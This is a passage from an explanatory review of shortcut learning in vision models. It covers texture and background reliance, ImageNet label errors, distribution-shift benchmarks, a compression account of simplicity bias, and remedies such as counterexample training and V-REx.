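| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| CLIP (vision transformer) | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

They conclude that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape, which the finer grid destroys. But the alterations were not equally strong. By their measurements, smoothing left about half of the texture, while the finer grid left less than a fifth of the shape. A network could therefore depend heavily on texture and still classify the smoothed images well.

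Comparing people and networks under the same alteration is safer. The ResNet-50 with basic training lost far more accuracy than people did in every column, and better training removed much of the difference without changing the network's design. Part of this improvement may come from augmentations that resemble the test alterations.

Texture is sometimes the right property. In the same study, networks that classified aerial and satellite images depended more on texture, and many of the classes in those images, such as fields, differ in texture.

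### Objects and backgrounds

In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) cut objects out of ImageNet photographs and pasted them onto other backgrounds. They grouped the images into nine broad classes, such as dogs, insects and vehicles. An ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 was 82.3% accurate when the new background came from the object's own class and 76.3% when it came from a random class. Both sets contain pasted objects, so pasting does not explain the difference. For a ResNet-50 trained only on the nine classes, accuracy fell from 89.9% to 75.6%. When the researchers searched for the worst background for each object, they found one that made the network predict the background's class for 87.5% of the objects.

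In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) replaced this two-way comparison with a scale. They measured how similar ImageNet classes are by comparing the weights that ten trained classifiers use for them, then pasted objects onto backgrounds from increasingly dissimilar classes. In all 35 models tested, accuracy was about 9 to 19 points lower on the least similar backgrounds than on the most similar. The result depends on how similarity is measured, because distances based on a dictionary of word relations gave a different curve. The trend reversed for a minority of backgrounds, more often for human surroundings than for natural ones.

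Some of these errors occur even though the network has detected the object. Bersch and colleagues found images for which many patches in a vision transformer indicated the right class but the final label followed the background. Re-ranking the classes by the evidence in the patches raised accuracy by up to 5.7 points, measured on the same images they had used to develop the method.

Backgrounds cause few of CLIP's errors on ordinary photographs. In *Concept Regions Matter*, Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025) masked groups of patches to trace errors to parts of the image. Only 9.1% of CLIP's errors on ImageNet came mainly from the background, while 46.6% were confusions between similar classes, such as chimpanzees and siamangs. But when they used an image-editing model to give objects from 33 classes new backgrounds, CLIP's accuracy fell by 23.8 points on average. The edits may have damaged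 some objects, but both results are what one would expect if CLIP uses the background as a shortcut, which causes few errors until objects appear against unusual backgrounds.

### When the category changes and the label stays

Shortcuts also cause the opposite fault, excessive invariance, in which an image changes so that people would put it in a different category, but the network gives it the same label. A network that classifies digits by colour alone has both faults. If a red 3 turns green, the label changes although the digit is still a 3. If a red 8 replaces the red 3, the label stays the same although the digit is now an 8. Both faults occur because an image crosses the network's decision boundary when its colour changes but not when its shape does.

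Xiao and colleagues found a strong case of this in a network trained on their nine classes. Against one particular background, it labelled 52% of the non-insect objects as insects. Bersch and colleagues removed the objects from images and filled the gaps with plausible background. Six representative models chose the missing object's class for 13.3% of the images on average, compared with 0.1% for guessing. People could sometimes guess the missing object too, and the models had no label for an empty scene, so the 13.3% mainly reflects how much information the background gives about the object.

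Models that answer questions about images can also fail to respond to a relevant change. The survey *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) describes tests that change the right answer by swapping the colours of objects, moving an object to the other side of a scene or editing the numbers in a chart. The model often gives the same answer as before. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) attributes some of these errors to training images in which certain objects and backgrounds usually occur together, which can lead a model to report an object that is absent.

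Adversarial training could encourage excessive invariance, because it trains networks to ignore some changes that alter what people see, as with the horse in the human study described earlier.

### Choosing a feature by its cost

A preference for simple solutions helps networks generalise, but the simplest property that fits the training labels may be a shortcut. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat the choice of feature as a problem of compression. Someone who wants to send a list of labels to a person who already has the images can first send a classifier and then the information needed to correct its predictions. The total length in bits is

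L(p) + sum over training examples (x, y) of [−log₂ p(y | x)]

where L(p) is the length of the description of classifier p, and p(y | x) is its confidence in the label y. An ideal compressor chooses the classifier with the smallest total.

For example, suppose a shortcut takes 100 bits to describe and gives the wrong answer for 5% of the examples. With two classes and a confidence of 95%, each label then costs on average

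−0.05·log₂ 0.05 − 0.95·log₂ 0.95 = 0.286 bits

The true feature takes 1,000 bits to describe but makes no errors, so the labels cost nothing more.

| Training examples | Total for the shortcut | Total for the true feature |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 386 bits | 1,000 bits |
| 3,140 | 999 bits | 1,000 bits |
| 10,000 | 2,964 bits | 1,000 bits |

The shortcut needs fewer bits in total until about 3,140 examples, when encoding its errors takes as many bits as the 900 it saved. If it were wrong for only 1% of the examples, it would need fewer bits until about 11,100. A shortcut with no exceptions in the training source would always need fewer bits.

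More data can also lead a compressor to favour a different cue over the true feature. Suppose 15% of the labels contradict the true feature, which adds 0.61 bits per example, while a complicated cue that takes 10,000 bits to describe predicts every label in the training source. After about 14,800 examples, the cue gives a shorter total description. If it is specific to that source, the compressor has then replaced a reliable feature with an unreliable one.

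Marty and colleagues tested both cases on coloured digits with small fully connected networks. In the first, shape always indicated the right class, while colour did so for 75% of the images. The networks relied on colour when the training set was small and on shape when it was larger.

In the second case, the researchers flipped 15% of the labels, so shape alone could give at most 85% accuracy. The images came from two environments with opposite colour codes, and a column of pixels at the edge of each image showed one of 50 patterns used only in that image's environment. A network that memorised all 100 patterns could work out which colour code applied and predict even the flipped labels. The networks relied on shape most at a medium number of examples, and relied on it less with more examples, as they learned to use the patterns.

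To predict when the networks would switch, Marty and colleagues estimated each feature's complexity from how much data a network needed to learn that feature alone. Across many versions of the task, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. This strongly supports the account in a simple setting. However, the complexity estimates come from training the same kind of network, so the experiment does not show that networks prefer features that are simple by some independent standard. Marty and colleagues also note that real features often overlap and are only partly predictive, in which case a network may blend them instead of switching.

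### New and deliberately varied test sets

*What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (2026) describes several test sets that use ImageNet's classes but take their images from different sources. The accuracies in the table come from *GRPO-TTA* (2026) and are for a mid-sized CLIP model.

| Test set | Images | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | original test photographs | 66.7% |
| ImageNet-V2 | new photographs, collected in a similar way | 60.9% |
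| ImageNet-Sketch | sketches | 46.1% |
| ImageNet-A | unaltered photographs that are hard for standard networks | 47.8% |
| ImageNet-R | artistic and other non-photographic versions | 74.0% |

CLIP's accuracy fell 5.9 points on ImageNet-V2, even though that set was an attempt to repeat ImageNet's original collection procedure. The figure for ImageNet-R looks better than it is because that set covers only 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, which leaves fewer ways to be wrong. ImageNet-A also has only 200 classes, but its images were chosen to be hard.

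Resistance to tiny alterations does not carry over to these natural differences. In *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026), a version of CLIP designed for robustness scored only 34.2% on ImageNet-A. SigLIP2, a newer model of the same type, did better in nearly all the paper's tests, possibly because its training data was more varied.

Large vision-language models, which answer questions about images, also rely on shortcuts. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) started with 11,225 multiple-choice questions that GPT-4o had answered wrongly. They kept 124 in which a misleading detail seemed to have caused the error, such as ski poles held by someone who is walking. All 15 models they tested did worse than chance on these questions, with accuracies from 15.3% to 37.9%, compared with 40.7% for guessing.

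The selection exaggerates the problem, because one strong model had already answered every question wrongly. OpenAI's o3 played no part in the selection, so its results are more informative. It answered 85.5% of ordinary questions correctly, but only 50.0% of those with generated images and 29.0% of the original 124. All 15 models date from 2025 or earlier, so these figures may not hold for current models.

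### Errors in the reference labels

A low score can also mean that the reference label is wrong. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) asked trained annotators to relabel ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, which most studies use as a test set. They found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong, including the labels on the 3.8% of images that contain no object from any of the 1,000 classes. A third of the images had more than one valid label.

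| Model | Accuracy, original labels | Accuracy, new labels |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 72.5% | 77.6% |
| Qwen3-VL | 71.0% | 77.0% |
| SigLIP2, largest version | 86.7% | 89.0% |
| EVA-02, trained on ImageNet labels | 91.3% | 91.4% |

The new scoring is more lenient because it accepts any valid label, yet EVA-02 hardly gained. It may have learned some of the dataset's labelling habits along with its categories. On images whose only valid label contradicts the original, EVA-02 was 35.6% accurate and GPT-5.4 46.1%, although EVA-02 was far more accurate overall. An earlier study of 625 classes, *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), found gains of up to 10.8 points for vision-language models. Its annotators also reviewed images on which GPT-4o's answer differed from the new labels, and in about half of these cases they adopted that answer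 or added it to their own.

The newer test sets contain wrong labels too. Volkov and colleagues took images on which GPT-5.4 and SigLIP2 agreed, and found that the reference label differed from the models' answer for 4.7% of them in ImageNet, 11.2% in ImageNet-V2 and 14.8% in ImageNet-A. They conclude that the later sets inherit and amplify ImageNet's errors. But the ImageNet figure uses corrected labels, so the comparison does not show that the later sets are worse than ImageNet originally was. The comparison also depends on the two models being as reliable when they agree on ImageNet-A as when they agree on ordinary photographs, which is doubtful because ImageNet-A's images were chosen to be difficult.

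Corrected labels show more clearly how unusual images affect accuracy. On toys, drawings and other imitations of objects, accuracy was 9.8 points lower than on all single-label images for EfficientNetV2, a convolutional network, but only 2.3 points lower for GPT-5.4. EfficientNetV2 was still more accurate on these images, at 79.0% against 75.6%. When the models saw only the largest object in each image, without its surroundings, accuracy fell by 10.8 points for EVA-02 and 5.6 points for Gemma 4, a vision-language model. Tight crops are unlike the images EVA-02 trained on, so the missing background may not explain its whole drop.

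### Comparing the errors of people and networks

A person and a network can be equally accurate and still fail on different images. If their accuracies are p₁ and p₂ and their errors are unrelated, both will be right or both wrong on a share

c_exp = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

of the images. Error consistency compares this with the share c_obs that researchers observe:

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

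If a network and a person are each 90% accurate, they should be both right or both wrong on 82% of the images by chance. If they actually match on 91%, κ is 0.5, and a κ of 1 would mean that they fail on exactly the same images. Burgert and colleagues cite later work by Geirhos's group in which even robust networks had different patterns of error from people.

The choice of training data can bring a network closer to human performance. In *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning* (2026), people and networks had to pick out the object whose shape did not match the others. VGGT, trained on several views of the same scenes, had a normalised accuracy of 83.0%, compared with 78.9% for people, a difference that was not statistically significant. DINOv2, which learned from single images and supplies the first stage of VGGT, reached only 28.5%. Training on several views may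 help because an object's appearance changes between views while its shape stays the same.

### More varied training data

The results for CLIP and SigLIP2 suggest that large and varied training sets weaken shortcuts. They do not remove shortcuts, since CLIP's accuracy fell with unfamiliar backgrounds, just as the accuracy of the other models tested by Bersch and colleagues did. Variety helps only if it breaks the association between the shortcut and the label. For example, another million photographs from a farm where every cow stands on grass would not make the cow and the grass any easier to separate.

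Geirhos and colleagues' repainted images broke the association with texture, but training on them alone reduced a ResNet-50's accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs from 76.1% to 60.2%. A ResNet-50 trained on both kinds of image, and then again on the ordinary ones, reached 76.7%. The repainted images also made networks more resistant to most of the distortions the researchers tried. Burgert and colleagues cite evidence that the repainting itself may cause this added resistance, whether or not the network relies more on shape.

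### Counterexamples

A more direct remedy is to train on examples in which the shortcut gives the wrong answer or none. Xiao and colleagues trained a network on images of objects with random backgrounds. It was 17.3 percentage points more accurate on such images than a network trained on the original photographs, but less accurate on the originals, where the background helps identify the object.

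Yang and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they trained a small version of the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL further on their generated images. Its accuracy on questions with misleading details that it had not seen in training rose from 35.2% to 78.4%, while its accuracy on ordinary questions fell by about 14 points. They suggest the model had learned a general skill of ignoring shortcuts. It may also have learned to avoid the most tempting answer, which was wrong throughout this training set but is usually right elsewhere. The test was also small, using only about 25 of the original questions.

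Instructions alone helped less. Warning GPT-4o in the prompt about misleading details raised its accuracy on the original questions from 16.1% to 41.9%, about the level of guessing.

### Training across several environments

When the strength of a shortcut varies between sources, a training procedure can use the variation to detect it. The method V-REx, from *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, minimises

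R_1 + … + R_m + β · Var(R_1, …, R_m)

where R_i is the average loss on source i, Var is the variance and β sets the strength of the penalty. In the coloured-digit task, colour is wrong for 20% of the digits in one training source and 10% in the other, while shape is wrong for 25% in both. With these error rates in place of the losses, colour costs 0.3 + 0.0025β and shape costs 0.5. Ordinary training, with β at zero, favours colour, but shape becomes cheaper once β exceeds 80.

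V-REx raised accuracy on the test source from 17.1% to 68.7%, but lowered it on the training sources from 87.4% to 71.5%. Some results in this comparison came from settings tuned on the test source, which engineers would not have in practice. The advantage disappeared in a stricter set of benchmarks, where the researchers chose the settings using only the training sources. On coloured digits, V-REx reached 52.1% and ordinary training reached 52.0%. On PACS, a set of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, they reached 85.8% and 85.7%. On OfficeHome, another collection, V-REx was slightly worse.

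The penalty also does harm when one source has noisier labels, because the network can then equalise the losses only by doing worse on the cleaner source. Nor does it discourage a shortcut that is equally reliable in every training source. If colour gave the right label for 90% of the digits in both sources, the losses from relying on colour would have zero variance, and V-REx would favour colour whatever the value of β.
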